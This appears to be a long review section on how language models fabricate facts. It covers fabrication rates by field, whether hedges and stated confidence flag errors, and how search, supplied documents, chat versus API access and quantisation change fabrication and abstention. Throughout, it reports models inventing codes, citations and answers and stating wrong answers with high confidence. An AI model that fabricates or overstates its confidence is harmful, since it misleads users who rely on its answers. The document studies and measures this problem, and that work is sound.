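Identifiers such as medical codes are arbitrary strings, so a model may be able to describe a disease well but have no way to work out its code. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) examines how models assign these codes to medical concepts in text. Models invented codes more often for rarer concepts, but the tendency was extremely weak, and the frequency of the exact phrase in the text made no measurable difference. The study counted frequencies in its own dataset, which may differ from those in a model's training text.

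### Differences between fields

Fields are hard to compare because they are tested with different kinds of questions. In *HALLUHARD*, models hallucinated far less on law than on medicine or research. But many of the legal questions come from bar exams and depend on well-known rules, while half of the research questions concern papers with 5 to 30 citations. The programming rates can't be compared with the others because they count whole replies, not single claims. Fan and colleagues used short questions and saw no clear difference between fields.

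Fabrication rates also differ widely within a single field, however. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) tested older models, including GPT-4o and o3, on the exam's writing task. Human annotators found that 66.9% of the references to court precedents were hallucinated, compared with 14.8% of the references to statutes. A country has far fewer important statutes than court decisions, and each statute probably appears in many more documents.

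Programming shows a similar pattern. Nearly all the models in *HALLUHARD* did best in Python, the most widely used of the four languages tested. GPT-5.2 without reasoning hallucinated in 22.7% of Python replies, compared with 39.3% for R, 41.3% for Scala and 44.0% for Elixir. The gap was smaller for Claude Opus 4.5, which hallucinated in 20.0% of Python replies and 23.3% of Elixir replies. Some prompts also encourage invention, such as a request for five Scala libraries for one narrow purpose or Smith and colleagues' request for ten references.

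The best comparison between engineering subfields measures the quality of answers rather than whether models invented them. *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (2026) reports that nearly all models scored highest in industrial engineering, while aerospace engineering and fire science were among the hardest subjects. Definitions were the easiest type of question and design problems the hardest. Weaker models' scores dropped more in the difficult subjects, possibly because their knowledge of engineering is patchier.

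The best model also varies by field. When Jackson and colleagues launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net scores in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Grok 4 Fast was sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. Those models are now a year old, so the ranking is out of date.

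Net scores depend on both how much a model knows and how readily it guesses, so they don't show whether Grok 4 led in health because it knew more medicine or because it guessed less. Artificial Analysis also rescales the scores within each field, so its charts show which model is strongest in law, but not whether models invent more in law than in medicine. The public questions from the launch version aren't enough to repeat the comparison for a narrow topic. There are about 600 across 42 topics, or roughly 14 per topic, which Jackson and colleagues warn is too few to judge a model in any one area.

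## Whether hedging shows the reader which answers are guesses

A wrong answer does less harm if its wording warns the reader to check it. An engineer who reads that coke's heating value is "probably about 28.0" may look it up, while one who reads that it is "28.0" has no reason to. But hedges are useful only if they appear more often on wrong answers than on right ones. If a model put "probably" in front of every answer, the reader couldn't tell which ones to check.

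Researchers measure this with AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Pick one wrong answer and one right answer at random. AUROC is the chance that the wrong one carries more doubt, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is useless. If answers are simply hedged or unhedged, then

AUROC = 0.5 + (h₁ − h₂)/2

where h₁ is the share of wrong answers with a hedge and h₂ is the share of right answers with one. A model that hedged 60% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones would score 0.7.

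A model that states 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time is well calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the reader find the errors. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) give this example in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*. In studies of factual questions, they found that the AUROC of models' confidence, which measures how well it separates right answers from wrong ones, mostly falls between 0.70 and 0.85. They also simulated a model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and withholds doubtful answers to reduce that to 5%. With an AUROC of 0.71, it has to withhold 52% of its right answers, and even at 0.85 it withholds about 28%. They therefore prefer hedging to withholding, because the reader still gets the right answers, provided that each hedge reflects the model's doubt about that particular answer.

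### Unprompted hedges in five open-weight models

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, tested the hedges that models produce without being asked to hedge. In May 2026 they put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, once in full and once with the subject removed. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" They told the models only to answer accurately and concisely. Two of the researchers then sorted the replies by wording into three levels. Phrases such as "I think" and "might" counted as hedged, and words such as "definitely" counted as assertive. Everything else, including plain statements and answers with "likely", went into a middle category.

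Hedges appeared on 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones, so 75.3% of wrong answers carried no hedge. The formula above gives an AUROC of about 0.57 for the two hedging rates. The published value, which also accounts for assertive answers, is 0.56.

A hedge was still a warning, since 64.0% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40.2% of unhedged ones. But hedges were too rare to flag many errors. The published figures imply that about 17% of all answers were hedged. Discarding them would reduce the share of wrong answers among those left only from 44% to 40%.

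| | Complete question | Subject removed |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59.9% | 31.8% |
| Wrong | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| Asked for clarification or declined | 1.7% | 33.7% |
| Wrong, as a share of attempted answers | 39.1% | 52.0% |
| Wrong answers with a hedge | 22.3% | 27.3% |
| Right answers with a hedge | 8.2% | 16.4% |

The incomplete questions do not explain the low AUROC, because the complete ones alone also give about 0.57.

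When a question omitted its subject, the models asked for clarification or declined about a third of the time and otherwise answered. Only 27 of the 471 answers to these incomplete questions named the subject the model assumed or pointed out that something was missing. Wrong answers to incomplete questions were not reliably more hedged than wrong answers to complete ones. Sadi and colleagues note that Kalai and colleagues would expect this behaviour from models that get no reward for abstaining. The results fit that explanation, but the experiment can't confirm it because it did not vary the rewards.

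The models missed 57.4% of the specialist questions they attempted and 34.0% of the general ones. This gap is weak evidence about technical work, because 34 of the 64 specialist questions come from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Another 28 are about clinical knowledge and two are about law. Hedging may also be less likely to flag misconceptions than other errors, since a model that has learned a popular error may repeat it with high confidence.

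Fourteen questions, all from a multiple-choice exam, referred to answer options that the models never saw. With these questions excluded, the error rate was still higher for specialist questions (54.5%) than for general ones (28.6%), and removing the subject still raised the error rate from 34.1% to 48.8%.

The measurement of hedging also has weaknesses. Sadi and colleagues switched reasoning off or set it to its lowest level, so models that reason at length may hedge differently. The two raters at first agreed only moderately on the wording (kappa 0.498), but they agreed on every reply after rereading their definitions and scoring the wording again. "Likely" did not count as a hedge, so some of the 75.3% did contain a mild warning.

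An audit before the analysis found a bigger problem in the correctness grades, where the raters had marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers. The team relabelled 247 replies as abstentions with help from an AI system. Both raters had made the same mistake, so their close agreement (a kappa of 0.853) did not reveal it.

### Whether newer models hedge more informatively

Hedges were a poor guide to errors in older models as well. In *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations*, Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) counted hedge words in replies from Llama 2, a model from 2023. The count's average AUROC was 0.53, close to chance, for separating wrong answers from right ones, but 0.75 for separating unanswerable questions from answerable ones.

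Gemma 4 31B hedged on 39% of its wrong answers, the highest rate among the five models from 2026. Its predecessor, Gemma 3 27B, hedged on 19%. Sadi and colleagues don't give each model's hedge rate on right answers, so it's unclear whether the newer Gemma is better at flagging its errors or just hedges more in general.

They tested no proprietary models. The best recent evidence on those compares a model's hedges with how consistent its answers are, rather than with whether they are true. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, told 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to hedge when uncertain. To estimate a model's confidence in a sentence, they asked the same question several more times and counted how many of the new replies did not contradict that sentence. They then averaged these estimates for each hedging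 phrase.

The models' average confidence varied little from one phrase to another. On a typical set of questions, the standard deviation of these averages was 8% of their mean for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 16% for GPT-5. The confidence behind a phrase also changed with the task. When Liu and Cohan used GPT-5's average for a phrase to predict its confidence in new sentences, they were off by 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1 for similar questions and by 0.26 for a different kind of question.

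Most models ranked the phrases fairly consistently from task to task, but much of that consistency came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. Excluding the unhedged sentences lowered the rank correlation for Gemini 2.5 Flash from 0.86 to 0.39. A reader can therefore learn something from whether a model hedges, but not much from whether it writes "probably" or "possibly".

How well a model hedges seems to depend more on its training than on its size. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) scores how well models' expressed confidence matches their consistency, where 1 is a perfect match. With prompts designed to improve the match, GPT-5 scored 0.61, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 0.67.

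The team then trained the small model to attach a confidence score to each sentence. It rewarded scores that matched the model's consistency, and gave extra weight to replies where the model also correctly judged how good that match was. A second model turned the scores into hedges. This raised Llama's result to 0.82, and Qwen3 8B reached 0.83.

Even if a model's hedging perfectly matched the consistency of its answers, some errors would go unmarked. A model that wrongly gives 28.0 for coke every time is consistent, so it would score well by sounding sure. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and think only more knowledge can remove them.

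### Asking for confidence as a number

A user can also ask the model how sure it is. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) gave 33 models up to 1,500 multiple-choice exam questions each and asked for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance), ranged from 0.498 for Gemma 3 1B to 0.806 for Claude Opus 4.6.

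Four of the models that Sadi and colleagues tested also appear in this study. gpt-oss-120b scored 0.800, although it gave a usable number for only about a third of the questions. Gemma 4 31B scored 0.771, Qwen3-Next 80B scored 0.637 or 0.745, depending on the version, and Gemma 3 27B scored 0.565. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different questions. But three of the four scored clearly above the 0.56 for unprompted hedges, which suggests that these models have some information about their likely errors that their ordinary wording leaves out. The view that restraint is trained separately from knowledge predicts such a gap.

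Stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones best in applied professional subjects such as law, medicine and accounting, with an average AUROC of 0.750. It was less informative in natural science (0.662) and formal reasoning (0.655), so it may be less useful to an engineer than to a lawyer.

Newer models often score higher, but not always because they give their wrong answers lower confidence. Cacioli looked at 321 questions that Gemma 3 27B had answered wrongly with a confidence of at least 70. Gemma 4 31B got 83% of them right, which explains most of its higher AUROC. On questions that only the newer model got wrong, its average confidence was still 91. Claude Opus 4.5 did become less confident in its wrong answers, with average confidence falling from 89 to 81 on the confident errors it shared with Opus 4.1. Opus 4.7 showed no further gain.

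Many models also use only the top of the confidence scale. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol rated its confidence at 90 or above for almost all its answers, with an average of about 98, but only 81–83% of those answers were right. Claude Fable 5's confidence ratings varied more. EHQ-3000's calibration scores showed similar overconfidence in several other models.

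Results on medical questions are better, though some rest on very few errors. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.919 for GPT-5's stated confidence and 0.644 for GPT-5 nano's. GPT-5 made only about six errors in 108 trials, so its AUROC could easily have been different.

The evidence is firmer on the probabilities that decision models such as Jev give. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.901 for Jev 1.13 and 0.895 for GPT-6 Luna Decisions on about 1,270 questions. Of the answers to which Jev gave a probability of at least 90%, 1.7% were wrong, compared with 10.8% for Solar Decide, another decision model. The same stated probability can therefore mean very different risks of error. These models also need a list of options,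 which most people with a technical question don't have.

When a model checks its own answers, its rejections are more informative than its confirmations. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), Gemma 3 27B answered 75.5% of a set of trivia questions correctly and then judged its answers. It confirmed 98% of the right ones but also 68% of the wrong ones. By these figures, about 84% of the answers it rejected were wrong, as were about 18% of those it confirmed, compared with 24.5% of all its answers.

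### Giving a less precise answer

A model can also show doubt by leaving out the details it is unsure of. If it writes that Einstein was born "probably on 10 March 1879", the reader can't tell whether the day, the month or the year is in doubt. (He was born on 14 March.) The answer "1879" is correct and leaves out the day and month.

Ellinger and Groh score right answers by how much they narrow down a span of 1,000 years:

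score = log(1000/w) / log(365,000)

Here w is the width of the answer in years. A correct day scores 1, a correct year 0.54, a correct decade 0.36 and a correct century 0.18. A wrong answer scores −1 however precise it is.

If a model has a chance p of getting the full date right and a chance q of getting the year right, the formula gives an expected score of 2p − 1 for the date and 1.54q − 1 for the year, so the model should give only the year when p is less than about 0.77q. Ministral 3 3B got 38% of its full dates right. Cutting its dates to the year raised that to 75% and raised the average score from −0.24 to 0.15. Well over half of its wrong dates therefore had the right year.

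A fixed rule like this also loses exact dates that the model would have given correctly. Ellinger and Groh instead tried to teach models to choose the level of detail for each question. They sampled 20 answers to each training question and trained the model to give the most precise value that at least 16 of them supported. If the answers had too little in common, they trained it to say it didn't know.

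| Model | Original answers | Best fixed level of detail | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5 1.2B | −0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Ministral 3 3B | −0.24 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.03 | 0.30 | 0.16 |

On the average scores for dates in the table, training beat the best fixed level for Ministral and Qwen, made no real difference for LFM, and did worse for Gemma. On other kinds of fact, training sometimes made Gemma's replies worse by leading it to answer questions it had previously declined. An automatic comparison rated Gemma's original reply better in 1,103 cases, and in 916 of those the trained model had replaced an abstention with a wrong answer.

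Asking the models to give a coarser answer when they were unsure raised Gemma's score on places from 0.19 to 0.33. It did not reliably help the smaller models, and Ministral's score on places fell.

This approach suits quantities better than identifiers. "About 25 million Btu per short ton" is true of coke and good enough for a rough estimate. But a lawyer who needs a section number, or a hospital that needs a diagnostic code, can't do much with an approximate one.

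### How readers respond to hedges

Hedges also have to change what readers do. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested whether they do with 210 people in the United Kingdom. They read recorded exchanges in which a person told GPT-4.1 which puzzle piece to place, and decided whether to accept each move. The model had chosen the right piece 36% of the time.

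| What participants saw | Accepted wrong moves | Accepted right moves |
|---|---|---|
| The model's original message | 78% | 79% |
| Message and a precise description of the piece | 57% | 79% |
| Message, description and hedges on wrong moves only | 36% | 74% |
| Message, description and hedges based on the model's own doubt | 50% | 60% |
| Original message and a view of the board | 30% | 65% |

When participants saw only the original message, they accepted wrong moves as readily as right ones. Precise descriptions and well-placed hedges each reduced acceptance of wrong moves by about 21 percentage points. But the researchers placed those hedges by looking up which moves were wrong, something no model can do.

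Hedges based on the model's own doubt were much less useful. Of the moves they marked, 69% were wrong, hardly more than the 64% for all moves. Participants still took these hedges seriously, and acceptance of right moves fell from 87% to 49% when one appeared. Overall, participants who saw these hedges were no better at telling right moves from wrong ones than those who saw only the descriptions.

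Choosing a puzzle piece is very different from asking about a statute or a fuel, and the participants had nothing at stake. Still, the experiment suggests that readers react to a hedge whether or not it is well placed. The hedges that Sadi and colleagues counted were better placed, since 64% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 44% of all answers. But a reader who trusted the unhedged answers would still have accepted three quarters of the errors. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) summarises earlier research which found that confident wording raises trust even in wrong answers.

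*Learning to Trust* (2026) found that people can learn through repeated experience to correct for an AI system's misleading confidence. They presumably need to find out which answers were wrong, which may take months when they rely on a model for specialised facts. They also need the model's hedges to keep the same meaning, and Liu and Cohan found that the meaning changes from task to task. A user who has learned how far to trust "probably" in a model's answers about contract law could therefore misjudge it in answers about fuels.

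## Whether it matters how the model is reached

Most of the rates given so far come from questions that researchers sent to a model through an API, without search or documents. Using a model in other ways can change the information available to it, how readily it answers, or both.

### The chat product and the API

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, compared the two most common routes, the API and the chat website. Between March and May 2026 the Stanford team put identical questions from nine benchmarks to seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems by both routes, running each benchmark five times. A program opened a fresh chat for every question and submitted it by both routes within seconds. The team turned off personalisation and, where they could, web search. They could not turn off search in Gemini, so they asked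 it not to use the web.

Across the nine benchmarks, accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than in the chat products. On 200 questions from AA-Omniscience, average accuracy was 49.9% through the API and 46.0% in the chat products, with partial answers counted as correct. The last column of the table gives API accuracy after the team added a system prompt, the hidden instructions that a chat product places before each conversation. The team used versions of these prompts that had circulated publicly.

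| System | API | Chat product | Gap (points) | API with system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Thinking | 63.2% | 61.5% | 1.7 | not tested |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Fast | 63.1% | 53.3% | 9.8 | 55.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 58.0% | 55.4% | 2.6 | 53.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.6% | 49.9% | 5.7 | 58.5% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 50.4% | 48.7% | 1.7 | 46.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44.9% | 41.4% | 3.5 | 49.7% |
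| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 14.1% | 11.6% | 2.5 | not tested |

The ranking barely changed between the APIs and the chat products. Gemini's Fast mode fell from second place to third, and the other systems stayed in the same order. A ranking based on API results is therefore a reasonable guide to which chat product will answer the most AA-Omniscience questions correctly. But on a general exam where all seven systems scored between about 92% and 96%, the two rankings were almost unrelated.

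Accuracy doesn't show what replaced the lost correct answers, and Wang and colleagues don't report how many replies were abstentions. Their written rule removes abstentions from the denominator, yet they report a usable grade for every AA-Omniscience reply. Claude 4.5 Haiku's score of 14.1% in the audit suggests that abstentions stayed in the denominator and counted as not correct. The rates from Jackson and colleagues imply that the model got 16% of all questions right, but about 42% of those it attempted.

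The four right answers per 100 that the chat products lost could therefore have become abstentions, which would lower the net score by about 4, or inventions, which would lower it by about 8.

The cause of the gap is also unclear. Adding a circulated system prompt to the API cut the gap for Gemini's Fast mode from 9.8 points to 2.2. For the two ChatGPT systems, it lowered API accuracy to slightly below that of the chat product. But it raised API accuracy for the two Claude models, which widened their gaps to more than 8 points. Across all the benchmarks, the average size of the gap fell only from 6.5 points to 6.4. The circulated prompts may also be incomplete or out of date.

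Sampling settings, which control how random each word choice is, had no measurable effect on accuracy on the two benchmarks where the team varied them. AA-Omniscience was not one of the two, so this is only weak evidence about how the settings affect accuracy there.

Reasoning effort may explain some of the gap. GPT-5.4 scored 49.9% on AA-Omniscience through the API with reasoning off and 58.0% with it on, a difference almost as large as the gap for Gemini's Fast mode. The team compared that mode with the API's low reasoning setting, but the chat product may use even less reasoning. The API and the chat product might also use different models, since the companies don't disclose exactly which version a chat product uses.

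Answers also vary between runs through the same route. When the team compared repeated runs of the same AA-Omniscience question, one run was right and the other was not in about 11% of pairs through the API and 14% in the chat products.

### Refusals on one route only

A much smaller study did record refusals. Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, asked models to rate, from 0 to 100, the scientific credibility of a pseudo-scientific claim about ethnicity and migration. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 refused in all 15 runs on the website but rated the claim 25 in all 20 runs through the API. GPT-5.1 Chat refused in 6 of 20 API runs.

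The ratings did not differ in a consistent direction either. Gemini 3 Pro rated the claim more favourably on the website than through the API, and GPT-4.1 rated it less favourably.

In these refusals the model objected to the claim's framing and did not admit ignorance, so they are weak evidence about technical questions. They do show that a model offered under the same name can decline every time through one route and never through another. If both routes used the same parameters, knowledge can't explain the difference, and the likely causes are the instructions and safety filters around the model. That fits the view that a model's restraint is separate from its knowledge.

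### Web search

On the missing-knowledge view, search should reduce fabrication by supplying facts the model lacks, though some questions have no answer for it to find. In the study by Fan and colleagues, search roughly halved Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate.

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models from 2024 and 2025 on 1,188 questions, with and without a search tool that allowed up to ten searches per question. Half of the questions had answers. The others asked about things nobody knows yet (who won the 2030 World Cup), contained a false assumption (how many eggs tigers lay) or were too vague to answer (the capital of Georgia, which could be the country or the US state). Clarifying questions and replies with essential caveats counted as abstentions.

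The first column of results in the table covers the answerable questions, and the second covers the unanswerable ones. The rows for eight models are recalculated from the published figures.

| Models | Set-up | Right | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | No search | 55.5% | 54.7% |
| All nine | Search of Wikipedia | 68.8% | 47.7% |
| Eight, without Hermes3-3B | No search | 58.0% | 52.7% |
| Eight, without Hermes3-3B | Search of Wikipedia | 70.7% | 50.2% |
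| Six | Search of Wikipedia | 71.4% | 50.2% |
| Six | Search of the live web | 72.3% | 46.5% |
| Six | Wikipedia, told to consider abstaining | 69.9% | 60.2% |
| Six | Wikipedia, shown examples of abstaining | 69.6% | 63.4% |

With search, the models answered many more questions correctly but abstained less often on unanswerable ones. Much of the average drop in abstention came from Hermes3-3B, a small model whose abstention rate fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. For the other eight models, search added about 13 correct answers per 100 answerable questions and reduced abstentions by only 2 or 3 per 100 unanswerable ones.

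Xie and colleagues suggest that models have trouble abstaining because people write far more about what is known than about what isn't. Only 13–22% of the documents that the models retrieved for unanswerable questions contained a sign that the question had no answer. The models abstained about 90% of the time or more when every relevant document contained such a sign, but less than 20% of the time when every relevant document seemed to support an answer. Part of this difference may come from the questions, since those whose documents contain such signs may be easier to recognise as unanswerable.

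The same problem could arise with technical questions, such as Alrajeh's questions about deadlines that a law doesn't set. A search would probably find pages about other deadlines, but few noting that the one asked about doesn't exist.

Further searching did not help models recognise unanswerable questions. When Xie and colleagues let OpenAI's o4-mini search more often, its accuracy levelled off after about seven searches while its abstention rate kept falling. GPT-4o mini also became less likely to abstain after a series of answerable questions in the same conversation, and many real conversations follow this pattern.

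Telling six models that they could abstain if a question was unanswerable more than made up for the loss. It raised abstention by 10 points and lowered accuracy by 1.5 points. A user can add a short instruction like this to any prompt. The result also suggests that the models could recognise more unanswerable questions than they declined by default.

The questions were general, and a model graded the replies, agreeing with human graders 84% of the time. The effect could well be larger or smaller for current models and specialised fields.

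### Limiting where the model searches

Some services let customers restrict a search to approved websites. Masanneck and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting*, tested this on three models from the AI search company Perplexity. They wrote 130 questions from the guidelines of the American Academy of Neurology. Each model answered every question four times using the open web and four times using only the academy's website and its journals' website. Two neurologists graded each answer as correct, inaccurate or wrong without knowing which set-up had produced it.

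| Perplexity model | Correct, open web | Correct, approved sites |
|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 60% | 78% |
| Sonar-Pro | 80% | 88% |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | 81% | 89% |

Restricting the models to approved sites mostly improved answers that would otherwise have been inaccurate, meaning incomplete or slightly misleading. It did less to prevent wrong answers. Sonar's rate of wrong answers fell by about a third from 11.7%, and the rates for the two stronger models hardly changed. The neurologists had no separate grade for abstentions and marked a reply wrong if it did not properly answer the question, so the study can't show whether approved sites make a model more likely to abstain when it finds nothing.

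The test also favoured the restriction, because the approved sites hosted the guidelines from which the questions came. An engineer who knows which agency publishes heating values could get a similar benefit by limiting the search to its website, but one who doesn't might exclude the page with the answer. Perplexity's models in March 2025 were built on Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-R1, so the percentages are weak evidence of how its current service performs.

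### Supplied documents

Users can also give the model the documents themselves. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) tested this with 35 open-weight models and more than 172 billion tokens. Software filled a database with invented facts, then used templates to turn them into documents. Roig therefore knew exactly what the documents did and did not contain, so a program could grade the answers without a judge model.

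Some questions were traps about things that appeared nowhere in the documents, or about details missing from a particular document. The fabrication rate is the share of these trap questions to which a model gave a specific answer. The table shows the rates at whichever temperature (the main control over randomness) kept them lowest. The first results column shows how often the model correctly answered questions about facts in a single document.

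| Model | Found facts present, 32,000 tokens | Fabrication, 32,000 tokens | Fabrication, 128,000 tokens | Fabrication, 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 97.7% | 1.2% | 3.2% | not tested |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 97.2% | 6.4% | 7.4% | not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 94.4% | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| GLM 4.6 | 94.1% | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 96.2% | 19.8% | 22.1% | 33.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 88.2% | 26.5% | 30.5% | not tested |
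| Llama 3.1 405B | 95.1% | 26.5% | 30.6% | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.0% | 40.0% | 32.2% | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.0% | 49.5% | 56.7% | not tested |

The best result was 1.19%, for GLM 4.5, but the median model fabricated an answer to about one trap in four, even with the shortest documents of 32,000 tokens (very roughly 24,000 English words). Roig could test only 11 models at 200,000 tokens, not including GLM 4.5, and all of them fabricated answers to more than 10% of the traps.

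Models usually fabricated more often when given longer documents, sometimes drastically more. GLM 4.6's fabrication rate rose from 7% to nearly 70%, although its developer supports documents of that length. A model has to check more text to determine that something is absent from a longer document, so some of these errors may be failures of reading. A user with a long manual would probably do better to supply only the relevant chapter.

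Finding facts and admitting that they are missing were different skills. Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 90% of the questions about facts in a single document, but invented answers to about half of the questions about facts missing from the documents. DeepSeek V3.1 fabricated only a quarter as often as its predecessor, V3. Missing knowledge doesn't explain these differences well, because every model was given the same documents. The differences are more consistent with training affecting a model's restraint separately from its ability to find facts.

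Roig concludes that a model's family predicts fabrication better than its size does. Size is a poor guide, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 did worse than both the 8- and 405-billion-parameter versions. But fabrication rates also vary a lot within families. The GLM models ranged from 1% to 16% at the shortest length, and the Qwen3 models from 7% to 57%, so a buyer needs results for the exact model.

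People who use an API or their own hardware can often choose the temperature, and zero is commonly recommended for factual work. Roig argues against a blanket rule because some higher setting gave less fabrication than zero in 53% of 90 comparisons. But that 53% was split among three higher settings, while zero was best in 47%, so zero may still be the best single choice if nothing else is known. With very long documents, though, models were much more likely to repeat themselves endlessly at zero.

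### When the document shows that something is missing

Models did much better on EHQ-3000's context-conditioned questions, where the word "redacted" replaces the missing value. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* compares replies to 259 of these questions with and without the value. Across 3,624 pairs of replies from 14 models, the models abstained or hedged 96.6% of the time when the value was missing and answered correctly 99.2% of the time when it was there. They did both in 95.8% of pairs, so a general reluctance to answer can't explain why they held back when the value was missing.

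These pairs cover only about a third of the 750 documents. The published scores for all 750 imply that restraint averaged at most about 91%, although the grading program tends to understate restraint.

Even so, the contrast with Roig's results is large. The blacked-out value probably explains much of it, because it shows the model exactly where information is missing. Roig's documents were far longer and contained no such marker. Real files usually lack one too, and a data sheet that omits a fuel's heating value seldom has a blank where the number should be.

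Restraint with documents also did not predict restraint about invented entities. Across the 14 models, the correlation between the two scores was −0.14. Amazon's Nova Pro ranked tenth on invented people, places and works but first on documents. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.55 to 0.31, so a modest link remains possible. The scores also reflect calibration, not only restraint. Still, a company that wants a model to answer from the company's files can't rely on a test of invented names and should test it on questions the documents don't answer.

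### The user's own hardware

Running an open-weight model locally changes the hardware and often the model too. Roig ran the same models on Nvidia H200, AMD MI300X and Intel Gaudi3 processors. Overall accuracy usually differed by less than one point between the Nvidia and AMD machines. Fabrication rates differed by up to 2.6 points, but two Nvidia servers of the same type differed by almost as much (24.0% and 21.6% for Qwen3 235B).

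DeepSeek V3.1 was the exception, fabricating answers to 14.4% of the traps on the AMD machines and 6.4% on the Nvidia ones, with the shortest documents and a temperature of zero. Roig suspects that the software running the model caused the difference, because the AMD servers had a version that was about two months older. A local user might therefore see a model's behaviour change after a software update, even though its parameters stay the same.

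All three processors are built for data centres. On a home computer, the bigger change is usually compression. Developers commonly store each parameter in 16 bits, so a model with 9 billion parameters takes up about 18 gigabytes. Quantisation compresses the model by storing the parameters less precisely. At 4 bits each, the same model takes up about 4.5 gigabytes. The lost precision could alter the small differences in scores that determine whether a model answers or abstains.

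Mild compression had little lasting effect in Roig's study, which included Qwen3 235B in its original form and in an 8-bit version.

| Document length | Fabrication, original | Fabrication, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 19.8% | 23.3% |
| 128,000 tokens | 22.1% | 21.8% |
| 200,000 tokens | 33.2% | 32.9% |

The compressed model did worse with the shortest documents, but the difference vanished with longer ones. If compression consistently weakened restraint, the gap should have appeared at every length.

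Compression can affect smaller models more strongly, and in either direction. *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention* (2026) compares 50 combinations of model and compression method with the uncompressed originals, using questions that test for social stereotypes. A model should abstain when it has too little information to choose between two people. Compression reduced biased answers in 26 combinations, and in 20 of those the model also abstained more often when it should have answered.

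Compression can make a model abstain more or less often, as the most extreme results show. One 8-bit method raised SmolLM2 1.7B's needless abstentions by 16 percentage points and its appropriate ones by 11. At 4 bits, Qwen3 1.7B made fewer needless abstentions and gave more biased answers in all 11 question categories. A developer's published abstention rate may therefore not apply to a compressed copy. Neither study tested compressed models on recall of specialised facts, where someone running a model locally would most need this information.

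Another way to save memory is to compress the model's stored record of the text it has read, which can discard the passage that contains the answer. *Compression-Aware Abstention* (2026) reports that models do not automatically abstain when this happens and needed extra training to do so. A local user who supplies a long manual and turns on this compression could therefore get an invented figure even though the manual contains the right one.

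### What the access mode hides

Users and researchers can't see much of what happens between a question to a hosted model and the reply. EHQ-3000 registered 21 routes to models, each a particular model served by a particular host. Six failed checks on the host, the model's identity, its use of reasoning or the reliability of its replies. One host no longer offered DeepSeek V3, for example, and GPT-5.5 did not return replies reliably enough to score.

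The researchers also could not assume that reasoning was off just because they had requested it, so they had to check the host's count of reasoning tokens for each reply. Two routes used many reasoning tokens despite the request.

The host can also matter. Scarso and colleagues first tried OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models. They abandoned it because ratings differed by up to 10 points out of 100 from those they got when they sent requests directly to the companies.

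Chat products can change without notice, so users may have to relearn how cautious one is. In late October 2025, Grok 4 on its website rated the pseudo-scientific claim from 10 to 92. Two weeks later its ratings were all between 70 and 75, while the average rating through the API had not changed. xAI, Grok's developer, published no explanation.

Most chat products show only the text of a reply, not the probabilities the model gave to other possible words. Nguyen and colleagues needed those probabilities to calculate the margin that predicts whether a model will answer or abstain. The EHQ-3000 researchers asked models to state their confidence in words, partly so that they could include closed models. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read the probabilities directly and keep its parameters unchanged for as long as they like.
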